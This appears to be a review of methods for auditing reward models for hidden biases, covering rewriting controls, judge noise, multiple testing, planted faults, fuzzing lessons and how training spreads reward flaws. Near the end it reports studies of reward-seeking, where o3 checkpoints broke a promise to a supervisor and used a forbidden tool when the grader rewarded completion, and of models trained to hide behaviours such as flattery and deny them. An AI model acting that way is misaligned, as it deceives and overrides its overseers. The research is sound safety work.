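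Because most of their attributes were rare in the sampled responses, Wang and colleagues generally used a single rewrite and compared it with the original. They reduced the risk of unintended changes by telling the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone. Their second condition, that the judge must prefer the version without the attribute, also helps, because both the judge and the reward model would probably favor an accidental typo correction. It doesn't help if the reward model scores a response higher for a side effect that the judge penalizes, such as a few unnecessary words.

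Using three rewriters also gives only partial protection. For individual responses, the score changes from any two rewriters correlated at 0.51 to 0.53. The attribute presumably explains part of this agreement, but habits the rewriters share could also contribute.

When Reber and colleagues tested leading reward models, length appeared to have a much larger effect when they compared ordinary long and short responses than when they used double rewriting. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of the simpler comparison. Rewriting about 25,000 film reviews twice cost them roughly $60, so double rewriting is affordable for many audits.

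### When noise alone produces a finding

The tool that measures a flaw can also react to changes that shouldn't matter. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied judges that look for social bias in text, which is different from bias in the judge's own scoring. Each of the study's 3,822 responses answered a question about two named people, such as which of two employees "lacked the stamina". The judge decided whether the response supported the first person, the second or neither.

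They then added noise to the responses in five ways:

- typos
- informal spelling, such as "u" for "you", with fillers such as "lol"
- missing punctuation and capital letters
- a colloquial version of the informal condition, with particles from Singaporean, Indian and West African English in place of the internet fillers
- a combination of the first three

The noise was meant to leave the meaning unchanged. Ryu and colleagues counted a change from "neither" to one of the people as fabricated bias, and the reverse as erased bias. The table gives results at the noise level they consider closest to real user text. At that level, the typo condition altered about 30% of words with three or more letters.

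| Judge | Verdicts changed by typos | Typos: fabricated / erased | Verdicts changed by combined noise | Combined: fabricated / erased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 31 / 9 | 1.8% | 36 / 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 / 24 | 2.1% | 28 / 38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 112 / 20 | 6.3% | 178 / 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 240 / 2 | 12.3% | 288 / 0 |

Missing punctuation had the smallest effect, changing between 0.7% and 4.3% of verdicts. The informal and colloquial conditions had similar effects, so the particular slang made little difference.

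Without typos, Llama labelled about 1,700 responses as supporting one of the people. Typos added 240 responses to that count and removed 2, an increase of about 14%. The errors hardly cancelled because nearly all of them went in the same direction. A larger sample would make the total more precise but would not correct this inflation.

The 3,822 responses came from 42 questions with different pairs of names. Under combined noise, Llama's fabricated verdicts outnumbered its erased ones on 41 of the 42 questions and tied on the other, so the pattern wasn't limited to a few unusual questions. Three more random versions of the noise gave similar results.

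Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have people check whether the noisy responses kept their meaning or whether the original verdicts were right. A judge might also be matching misspelled names to the options instead of reasoning about the people. The measurement would still depend on spelling under any of these explanations, and results from the two stronger judges show that such a large dependence is avoidable.

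A fuzzer that alters characters at random and uses an LLM judge as its oracle may likewise report that the reward model failed when the judge was actually reacting to the noise. The errors may be less one-sided in other judging tasks, so a tester would need to add the same noise to responses with known verdicts and see which way the judge's verdicts shift.

### Testing many candidates

False alarms also arise by chance, and their number grows with the number of attributes tested. Suppose an auditor tests 100 attributes, none of which affects the score, and reports a bias whenever the p-value is below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the attribute has no effect.) The expected number of false findings is $100\times0.05=5$. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%.

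The usual safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, an attribute needs a p-value below 0.0005, and the probability of one or more false findings is at most 5%. But the stricter threshold also misses some real biases. The number missed depends on the size of each bias relative to its standard error, the typical random error in the measurement. This table assumes normally distributed errors and a one-sided test.

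| Size of the real bias, in standard errors | Recall at p < 0.05 | Recall at p < 0.0005 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 64% | 10% |
| 3 | 91% | 39% |
| 4 | 99% | 76% |
| 5 | over 99% | 96% |

For a bias of three standard errors, the correction lowers recall from 91% to 39%. The auditor could restore recall to 91% by testing about 2.4 times as many pairs of responses, since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

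Wang and colleagues say their correction may be "overly conservative" but consider it more important to eliminate false positives. To miss fewer real biases, they screen candidates on one set of prompts and test the survivors on another. Correcting for ten survivors on a topic requires a p-value below 0.005, while correcting for all 320 candidates would require one below 0.00016. The final test would detect a bias of three standard errors 66% of the time with the first threshold and 27% with the second. The screening may still discard some real biases before that test.

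Requiring the judge to dislike an attribute gives limited protection against false alarms. An attribute that neither model reacts to would have to pass both tests by luck, with a probability of about 1 in 400 at the 0.05 threshold. But the search favors attributes that the judge clearly dislikes, which pass the judge's test easily, so the reward model's test still carries the full 5% risk of a false alarm.

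### Counting distinct faults

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. Many compared single runs, stopped after a few hours, or treated the number of crashing inputs as the number of distinct bugs.

To see how misleading such counts could be, they fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small programming utility, with two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast. They collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule classified as unique. They then ran every input on 812 later versions of the program. If an input stopped crashing the program after a bug fix, they attributed the crash to that bug.

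Nine fixes accounted for nearly all the crashing inputs. One bug caused 31,103 of the crashes and another caused only two. AFLFast found far more crashing inputs than AFL, but the difference in the number of bugs was small and not statistically significant.

Another common method groups crashes by the last few functions the program called. This produced 595 groups for the nine bugs. It could also hide a bug, because about 16% of the groups contained crashes from more than one bug. Both inputs that triggered the rarest bug fell into groups with other bugs, so a tester who kept one example from each group might have missed it.

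Comparing single runs can even reverse a result. In single runs on another program, AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs, the median was 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. Wang and colleagues also compared search versions using single runs, so their comparison should be read with the same caution.

In *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested systems that combine a neural network with explicit reasoning, for example by recognising handwritten digits and then doing arithmetic with them. They counted all failures, then distinct combinations of a starting input and a wrong output, and then the clusters they got by splitting these combinations according to the network's internal activity. The table compares one of their own search methods with two earlier methods with the same number of tries.

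| Search method | All failures | Distinct input and wrong output | Clusters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wen and colleagues' calibrated search | 74,506 | 10,719 | 11,508 |
| TensorFuzz | 27,940 | 5,610 | 6,210 |
| DeepHunter | 14,670 | 5,300 | 5,450 |

The calibrated search found about five times as many failures as DeepHunter by the raw count, but only about twice as many by either of the other counts. Wen and colleagues warn that they have not verified that the clusters have separate causes. The failures all came from 20 starting inputs for each of nine combinations of task and system, so the number of underlying faults could be far lower than any figure in the table.

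Reward models rarely come with later versions that each fix one flaw, but a tester can imitate such a fix for some flaws. For example, to find out how many failures come from extra spaces, the tester could reduce every run of spaces to one before scoring and count the failures that disappear. The tester has no equally simple way to remove padding.

### Planted faults and mutation analysis

To measure recall, a tester has to know which faults exist. Nobody has a complete list of a reward model's natural faults, so testers plant known faults and count how many a method finds.

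In software, mutation analysis does this automatically. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, describe the procedure. A tool creates many copies of a program, each with a small change, such as "<" replaced by "≥". Each altered copy is a mutant, and a test "kills" the mutant if it detects the change. The estimated recall is

$$\frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants created}-\text{equivalent mutants}}.$$

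An equivalent mutant behaves like the original, so no test can detect it. One example is a program changed to recompute an answer instead of checking for a saved one. Earlier studies estimated that 10% to 23% of mutants are equivalent. Identifying them all is difficult, so testers often report the share of all mutants detected, which understates recall.

The method assumes that real programs are nearly correct, so real faults resemble small changes. It also assumes a coupling effect, where tests that detect simple faults will usually detect complex ones too.

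Görz and colleagues compared four fuzzers on 141,278 mutations in seven programs. The best, AFL++, ran the altered code for 30.9% of the mutations and detected 28.3% of those, or 8.8% of the total. The first percentage depends on the generator and the second mostly on the oracle. Adding a sanitizer, which makes more faults visible, raised the second percentage to 34.2% but the total detected only to 9.1%. The fuzzer must therefore have reached fewer of the mutations, about 27%, perhaps because the extra checks slowed it down.

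A test of a reward-model search can separate the same two stages, triggering a planted fault and recognising it.

### Three planted biases

Wang and colleagues used planted biases to test the first step of their search, in which a language model proposes attributes. They chose three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect:

- an affirmative opening, such as "Sure" or "Certainly"
- section headings
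- bulleted or numbered lists

The experiment used the same reward model as both the model under test and the judge. If a response had the planted attribute, the experiment added a fixed bonus to the score from the model under test and subtracted the same amount from the judge's score. It also added random noise to both scores to represent the effects of all other attributes. A trial succeeded if the language model proposed the planted attribute.

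For affirmative openings, Wang and colleagues kept the bonus fixed and varied the noise. The language model could still propose the attribute when the bonus was very small compared with the noise. They suggest that the model also proposes attributes that don't distinguish high scores from low ones. It may mention "Sure" simply because it is a noticeable way to start a response, so this result isn't clear evidence of sensitivity. All three attributes are familiar, so good recall here is weak evidence that the search would propose something as odd as triple spaces.

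They also varied how common the attribute was among the responses by choosing different combinations of attribute and topic. Recall was highest when a substantial share of the responses had the attribute and a substantial share did not. With only ten trials per point, the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

Simple sampling explains much of this result. To notice what distinguishes responses with an attribute, the language model needs to see at least one response with it and one without. If each of $n$ independent responses has the attribute with probability $p$, they all have it with probability $p^n$ and all lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of seeing both kinds is therefore

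$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of responses with the attribute | Chance of seeing both kinds among 16 responses |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

An attribute that appears in 1% of responses will usually be missing from a sample of 16. The search can also miss an attribute that appears in nearly every response, because the sample may contain no responses without it for comparison.

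With 16 responses to each of 16 prompts, the chance that at least one prompt has responses both with and without the 1% attribute rises to 92%. But the language model would then have to pick out an attribute that may appear in only one or two of the 256 responses.

Later rounds of the search can make up for some of this. Five of Wang and colleagues' 17 final candidates, including triple spaces, appeared in 0.0% of the sampled responses. The planted-bias experiment didn't test those rounds or the filters and significance tests that can reject a correct proposal. If a search proposed 80% of the real biases, kept 70% of those during filtering and confirmed 60% of those that remained, its overall recall would be about 34%.

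Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That is plausible for common attributes that readily appear in a language model's output. The experiment gives much less reason for confidence about rare or unfamiliar ones.

### Whether planted faults are too easy

Recall on planted faults overstates recall on natural faults if the natural ones are harder to find. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of computer time on programs with planted bugs. Three of the programs also contained 50 known natural bugs.

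| Program | Planted bugs found | Known natural bugs found |
|---|---:|---:|
| file (three test versions) | 307 of 308 | 0 of 4 |
| SQLite | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 |
| tcpdump | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 |

Bundt and colleagues suggest that location explains much of the difference. The planted bugs tended to be close to the program's main path, the code that fuzzers reach easily. But bugs planted further away may be impossible to trigger. This may partly explain why, in a JPEG decoder, the fuzzers found only one of 97 bugs planted at the edge of the code that earlier inputs had reached.

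Mahmud found a smaller gap in the same direction. On 42 circuit designs, the 12 language models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. A planted bug usually changes one visible symbol, while a language model's mistake may sit in code that looks right throughout. Mahmud also found that six apparently buggy circuits worked correctly and had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulator. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of all the "missed" bugs.

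Other evidence supports using planted faults, or mutants, as stand-ins for real ones. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that mutants represent real bugs well in form and behaviour. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites three studies, one of them at Google, in which tests that detected mutants also tended to detect real faults. Görz and colleagues found that 71 of 100 recent security flaws were coupled to a mutation.

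These findings are compatible with those of Bundt and colleagues because mutation tools change code throughout a program, while the planted bugs in that study clustered where fuzzers already went. A correlation between killing mutants and finding real faults also doesn't mean that the two rates are equal. Suppose two methods find 90% and 60% of planted faults but only 50% and 30% of natural ones. Testing on planted faults would show which method is better but greatly overstate the recall of both.

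Testers can plant faults in a learned system's data or code before training, or in the trained network. Ahmed and colleagues compared how closely each kind matched real faults in what tests could detect, and the faults planted before training were significantly more realistic. However, each of these requires training a new model, and in earlier studies they took roughly 60 to 150 times as long to create as faults planted after training.

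Wang and colleagues' planted biases are further from natural ones than either of those kinds, because they were added to the score after the reward model produced it. Every response with the attribute also received the same bonus, whereas the natural preference for triple spaces varied from topic to topic. A more realistic test would alter the preference data so that people appeared to choose responses beginning with "Sure" more often, then train a new reward model on that data. Ahmed and colleagues did not study reward models, so the benefit of such a test is still a guess.

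In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, and to deny having it. An AI agent discovered the behaviours more often when the training used synthetic documents than when it used demonstrations, and better training against confessing made them even harder to find. Recall in a reward-model search could likewise depend on how the tester planted the biases, so it would be safer to plant each bias in several ways and report the results for each way separately.

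## Whether training or use would reach the failures found

Recall counts every flaw equally, although some flaws hardly ever affect a response. Fixing fifty flaws that each affect one response in a billion improves a reward model less than fixing one that affects one response in a hundred.

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared testing methods by how often a program still fails in use after testers have fixed the failures they found. In operational testing, testers draw inputs with the same frequencies as in use, while in debug testing they look for inputs that seem likely to make the program fail. Most searches and audits of reward models are debug testing, whether or not they start from a list.

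### Failures found and reliability gained

The model sorts a program's failing inputs into regions, each of which a single fix would repair. An input in use falls into region $i$ with probability $q_i$, and a debug test does so with probability $d_i$. After $T$ debug tests, the region remains undetected with probability $(1-d_i)^T$. The expected probability of failure in use is then

$$E_{\text{debug}}=\sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^T, \qquad E_{\text{operational}}=\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^T.$$

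Both formulas assume that testers recognise every failure and that each fix removes a whole region without causing new failures.

With a single region, debug testing is better if $d$ is larger than $q$. If a debug test takes ten times the resources of an operational one, it has to be about ten times as likely to hit the region to do as well.

When there are several failure regions, it also matters which ones the tests hit. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing failures that almost never occur in use while the common ones remain. In one example, a program fails on 1.5% of inputs. One large region accounts for 1%, and five small ones account for 0.1% each. The debug tester and the operational tester each run six tests. The debug tester aims one at each region, with a 1% chance of hitting the large one and a 50% chance of hitting each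 small one.

| | Operational testing | Debug testing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of finding any failure | 9% | 97% |
| Expected failure rate after fixes | 1.44% | 1.24% |
| Chance of a failure rate of 1% or less after fixes | 5.8% | 4.1% |

Debug testing was about eleven times as likely to find a failure, yet slightly less likely to reach the target of 1%.

The opposite happened in another example, where debug testing was less likely than operational testing to find a failure in 400 tests (64% against 69%) but left a slightly more reliable program, because it was good at finding the most common failure. Operational testing caught up after about 1,318 tests.

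Frankl and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. Debug testing works well if testers can tell where failures are likely and which ones will be common in use. Without that knowledge, operational testing may be better, and it also provides an estimate of the reliability achieved. But if the remaining failures are extremely rare, operational tests will almost never trigger them, and only debug testing could bring further improvement.

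### How training changes the inputs

A reward model's inputs in use are the responses of the policy in training, so the values of $q_i$ change as the policy does. If training includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$, the policy that best meets the training goal is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose 0.01% of the initial policy's responses contain triple spaces, and the reward model gives them a bonus of 0.5. If these responses are otherwise no better or worse than the rest, the formula multiplies the odds of triple spaces by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, their share rises to 1.5%. With $\beta=0.05$, it rises to 69%.

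If the reward model instead subtracts 0.5, the odds fall by the same factor. So training makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer. Underrating an isolated good response does little harm, because the policy has other good responses to learn from. Underrating a whole class of good answers is more serious, because the policy may stop giving them.

Actual training stops short of this optimum and can reinforce only the responses it samples. In a million samples, a kind of response with a probability of one in 10,000 will appear about 100 times, but one with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear unless training first makes it more likely.

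### A rare failure under best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling can make a rare failure common without changing the policy. Suppose each sample has a probability of 0.0001 of being a bad response that the reward model scores above all the good ones. The probability of at least one among 1,000 samples is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 0.095.$$

Whenever such a response appears, choosing the highest-scoring sample selects it.

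| Samples per prompt | Chance that the selected response is the bad one |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 16 | 0.16% |
| 256 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

Testers can use this selection to find the failure. If they read 100 random responses, they have a 1% chance of seeing it. If they sample 1,000 responses to each of 100 prompts and read only the winner for each prompt, they can expect to see it nine or ten times, assuming the flaw applies equally to every prompt. They must generate and score 100,000 responses, but they read only 100.

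### Biases that reached trained policies

OpenAI's models are a clear case of an unexpected reward preference spreading to a policy. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* compares responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. A reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit also spread to other modes.

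An auditor would be very unlikely to include goblins in a list of suspected biases. OpenAI first noticed that its models kept mentioning goblins, and then traced the habit to the reward.

*BiasReducer* tested more familiar biases by training one policy with a reward model and another with the same model after an edit that reduced its biases. The original reward model, based on Mistral 7B, was so strongly biased that it chose the human-preferred response in only 20% of test pairs where style conflicted with human preference. Claude Sonnet 5 rated both policies' responses for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, with lower scores being better.

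| Policy | Reward model used in training | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | None yet | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None yet | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both biases reached both policies, and editing the reward model prevented most or all of the increase. But the same reward model raised Qwen's verbosity by 0.21 and Llama's by only 0.04, so the size of a bias in the reward model doesn't determine its effect on a policy. The changes in sycophancy are small and may be partly due to chance.

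Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the initial policy matters. Training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on whether the policy's sycophantic responses score higher on average than its other responses. In their computational experiments, such gaps were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration tested.

The same reasoning works for other attributes. If a share $p$ of the initial responses has an attribute, and these responses score $g$ points more than the rest on average, a small amount of training changes the share by about

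$$\frac{p(1-p)\,g}{\beta}.$$

With the same gap, the initial change is 2,500 times as large for an attribute in half the responses as for one in 0.01%. This helps explain why verbosity can spread quickly while an odd preference has no visible effect at first.

The gap $g$ comes from comparing ordinary responses. Wang and colleagues rejected this comparison as a measure of bias, but it is a good predictor of early training. Headings could become more common because they occur in better answers, even if the reward model gives no bonus for the headings themselves. Triple spaces could become rarer despite their bonus if they occur mostly in bad answers.

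### Fixing one bias can release another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with the Skywork reward model in which Wang and colleagues found the preference for triple spaces. They did four runs with no length penalty and four with each of two length penalties of different strengths.

Without a penalty, training didn't change the policy's stated confidence or its accuracy on factual questions. With the strongest penalty, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. The policy may have become overconfident because hedges make responses longer.

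An audit of the reward model on a fixed set of responses could have missed this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on such a set can always distinguish a successful fix from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. In their example, removing a reward for length changes the true quality of the trained policy's responses by $-\rho/\beta$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and quality in the initial policy's responses. The fix therefore helps if the initial policy's longer responses tend to be worse, and does harm if they tend to be better. The audit gives the same result in both cases because its responses don't come from that policy.

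The main measurements in this experiment would not show whether the policy learned to add triple spaces. Wang and colleagues wanted to find biases without first training a policy, so their results don't show this either. They speculate that the reward model's preference for invented details could help explain why language models become more convincing during training, but this too needs to be tested on a trained policy.

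### Policies that act on beliefs about the grader

So far, a policy has had to produce an overrated response by chance before training could reinforce it. A policy that reasons about how its responses are scored might find such responses more directly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They asked whether each version would follow the preferences of its grader (the process that scores its outputs) over those of users or developers.

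For one test, they fine-tuned two copies of a version on invented documents. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these results:

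| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Later versions might simply have absorbed the documents better in general. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues also set other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, against each other over neutral choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while the results for the other pairings changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and smaller and mixed on the other two.

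They also tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party for all three on short Python tasks. But on the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader.

If a policy came to believe that its scorer rewards triple spaces, it might start using them even if it had almost never done so before. The experiments don't show that this happens with a real flaw. The documents stated what a fictional grader rewarded, whereas a policy in ordinary training would have to infer what its scorer rewards from the rewards it receives or from clues in the task.

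### Which responses to test on

There is a strong case for testing on responses from the policies developers intend to train. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N sampling or a short reinforcement learning run with at least two initial policies from different model families, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. Such tests give most weight to the flaws that optimization exploits. Using more than one policy matters because, as Fein and colleagues warn, a reward model that favors one model family's style may give a policy from that family inflated scores regardless of quality.

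The argument for also testing unlikely responses is that nobody can predict which responses optimization will favor. To be 95% confident that a feature occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, a tester needs to check about 30,000 responses and find none with the feature. Even then, best-of-N sampling with 1,000 samples could select a response with that feature almost 10% of the time. A short training run may also end too early to reveal a failure, since o3's tendency to side with the grader was much stronger late in its training.

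The number of unlikely responses is practically unlimited, and most will stay unlikely throughout training and use. Correcting the scores of thousands of jumbled strings found by gradient-based search could therefore take a lot of work and prevent few failures that would occur in practice.

Samples from the policy seem the better guide to what to fix first. A wider search can then add possible flaws to watch for during training. For example, a line of code could count triple spaces in ordinary samples, best-of-N winners and samples from each saved version of the policy. A rising count would show that training was reaching the flaw. Tracking is much easier for a bias that testers can describe than for a single wrongly scored response, which the policy may never repeat word for word.

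A failure's importance also depends on its severity. Frankl and colleagues leave the consequences of failures out of their model, but suggest applying it separately to failures of different severity. A reward model that overrates dangerous instructions once in a million responses may need fixing before one that overrates mentions of goblins every day.

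## Failure classes that each method finds and misses

Wang and colleagues used search to find the preference for triple spaces in the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou and colleagues audited the same model with JudgeBiasBench, their benchmark of twelve named biases. Neither team set out to compare the two methods, but their results overlap enough to show what each found that the other did not.

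### The audit of the Skywork model

To build JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs of responses for each bias from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset in which people marked the better response in each pair. They then changed the pairs so that a biased scorer would tend to pick the worse response.

For seven style biases, Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite both responses, weakening the attribute in the better one and adding it to the worse one. For gender and race, they put a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" at the start of the better response. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the changed responses, and the researchers kept a pair only if its choice matched the original human choice. This left 291 to 397 pairs per bias.

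The other three tests examine the effects of the order of the responses, a claim that most people prefer one response, and a phrase between the responses that suggests second thoughts. Zhou and colleagues did not apply these tests to reward models, which score each response separately.

Their measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

$$\text{BSR}=\frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly before the change and wrongly after it}}{\text{pairs ranked correctly before the change}}.$$

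If a reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and the change reverses 12 of those, the rate is 15%. The table gives the Skywork model's results, with counts calculated from the published rates and test sizes. The last column shows the most similar attribute among the ten that passed both of Wang and colleagues' final significance tests.

| Bias tested | Correct before | Wrong after | BSR | Most similar attribute from the search |
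|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Race | 261 | 55 | 21.1% | None |
| Formatting | 250 | 51 | 20.4% | None |
| Length | 245 | 38 | 15.5% | None |
| Gender | 276 | 42 | 15.2% | None |
| Sycophancy | 249 | 34 | 13.7% | Praise for a conspiracy believer's vigilance |
| Concreteness | 290 | 23 | 7.9% | Technical terms explained in brackets |
| Assertiveness | 302 | 19 | 6.3% | None |
| Emotional tone | 318 | 15 | 4.7% | None |
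| Authority | 303 | 11 | 3.6% | Unsourced quotation from an official |

The overall rate was 11.4%. Five of the other six reward models in the study had rates between 20.6% and 26.6%, including one that was just as accurate on the unchanged pairs. An audit can therefore distinguish models that score the same on an ordinary accuracy test.

But 11.4% probably overstates how biased the Skywork model is. The changes turned 288 correct rankings into wrong ones and 243 wrong rankings into correct ones. Accuracy over all nine tests fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%, and the difference between the two counts was not quite significant (p = 0.056). For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the counts over all twelve tests were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

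Rewriting any pair of responses will reverse some close rankings, and the sensitivity rate counts only the reversals in one direction. The two-way counts combine all nine tests, so corrections in one test could hide a strong bias in another. A control in which Gemini rewrote the responses without changing the attribute would show how many reversals to expect from rewriting alone.

### What turned up on only one side

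Seven of the search's ten attributes have no clear counterpart on the benchmark's list. These seven include triple spaces, a claim to learn continuously, and an opening that promises objective analysis "without personal or political bias". All ten attributes come from five of the 20 topics, such as conspiracy theories and questions about the model's consciousness. HelpSteer3's prompts are much more general, so the audit may have had few chances to trigger these preferences.

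The search returned nothing about length, although the audit found 38 reversals. Wang and colleagues told the rewriting models to keep each response about the same length, which makes a length bias hard for the search to find. The search also returned nothing about race or gender. None of the 20 topics was about identity, and an AI model answering a question about Python or medical advice is unlikely to claim a race or gender.

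The search's results on formatting are harder to explain. In a separate check of seven formats, Wang and colleagues found that bold type raised the Skywork model's scores on how-to guides by an average of 1.04 points. The model also favors lists in these guides. The search covered how-to guides but reported neither preference. The most likely reason is that Claude, acting as the judge, also considered bold type and lists suitable for a how-to guide, in which case they did not meet the definition of a bias.

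Authority had the lowest rate in the audit, but an unsourced quotation from an official raised scores by 1.1 to 1.3 points in the search. This is partly because a bias in the audit has to overcome the gap between two different responses. Before the changes, the better response scored an average of 9.15 points more than the worse one, and a bonus of 1.2 points can reverse a pair only if the gap is smaller than 1.2 points. The search compares each response with its own rewritten copy, so the same bonus produces a clear average difference.

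The topic probably matters too. Wang and colleagues found the preference for quotations in responses to questions about events that never happened. A good response to such a question contains little information, and a false quotation may look like a useful addition.

The methods also use different thresholds for reporting. The search reported an attribute only if it passed strict significance tests and Claude disfavored it, while the audit reported a rate for every bias on its list. So an attribute missing from the search results may still be a bias, and a positive rate in the audit may come partly from the rewriting.

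### Eight classes of failure

The Skywork comparison mostly covers style and presentation. The following table adds other kinds of failure, including some that neither test was designed to detect.

| Class of failure | Hypothesis-free search | Specification-driven audit |
|---|---|---|
| Surface artefacts, such as spacing | Can reach odd ones by varying earlier candidates | Finds them if the list includes them and the test compares scores |
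| Common stylistic biases | Finds those that the oracle dislikes | Finds them well, given a control for rewriting |
| Biases confined to one topic | Finds them if it searches that topic separately | Often averages them away |
| Unequal treatment of groups | Found in a ranking of single words, but not in searches for describable biases | Tests them directly by exchanging one group for another |
| Failure to react to a change that matters | Mostly misses them | Finds them with directional tests |
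| Rare triggers | Finds some, with unknown recall | Finds them only if someone thinks of the trigger |
| Errors shared with the oracle | Misses them | Finds them if the right answer comes from elsewhere |
| Errors in the specification | Does not test it | Mistakes them for faults or passes over them |

### Surface artefacts

*reWordBench* was published eleven months before Wang and colleagues' paper, and its written list of 28 kinds of change already included the spacing that their search later found. One of these changes puts spaces around every punctuation mark. The benchmark applies it to both responses and checks whether the better one still scores higher. If the extra spaces add 1.2 points to both scores, the reward model passes because the order stays the same.

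Comparing each response's score before and after the change would reveal the bonus. *reWordBench* also includes this comparison, and its changes shifted leading reward models' scores substantially. Whether an audit finds a spacing flaw therefore depends on the test as well as the list.

The search didn't require anyone to suspect spaces beforehand, but its success was shown on one reward model with one chain of variations. There appears to be no published experiment that plants several such artefacts in a reward model and counts how many each method finds.

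### Common stylistic biases

For a familiar bias such as length, an audit takes less effort than a search and is easier to repeat on other models. Zhou and colleagues ran the same tests on 18 reward models and LLM judges and found that length, position and formatting were among the most persistent problems. Searches can also find familiar biases, and an explainer that He and colleagues trained did report padding, but this adds little if a standard test already covers them.

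However, a named bias can be too broad. On a wide mixture of prompts, bold type raised the Skywork model's score by 0.39 points, while emojis lowered it by 2.20. A test that adds both as "formatting" could find almost no effect, or an effect in either direction, depending on how much of each the rewriter uses. Testing the formats one at a time, as Wang and colleagues did in their check, avoids this problem.

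### Biases confined to one topic

Wang and colleagues found the preference for triple spaces because they searched topic by topic. An even mixture of the same topics would have hidden it almost completely. JudgeBiasBench gives one rate for each bias across many kinds of prompts, so it could miss such a preference even if it tested for spacing.

The effects of biases on LLM judges also vary by subject. When Lai and colleagues rewrote wrong answers to reflect the biases their search had found, Mistral's error rate rose by 15.8 percentage points on mathematics but fell by 0.4 points on reasoning. Qwen3-8B's error rate rose more on reasoning (10.7 points) than on mathematics (2.5 points). An average across subjects would therefore be a poor guide to either judge's errors on one subject.

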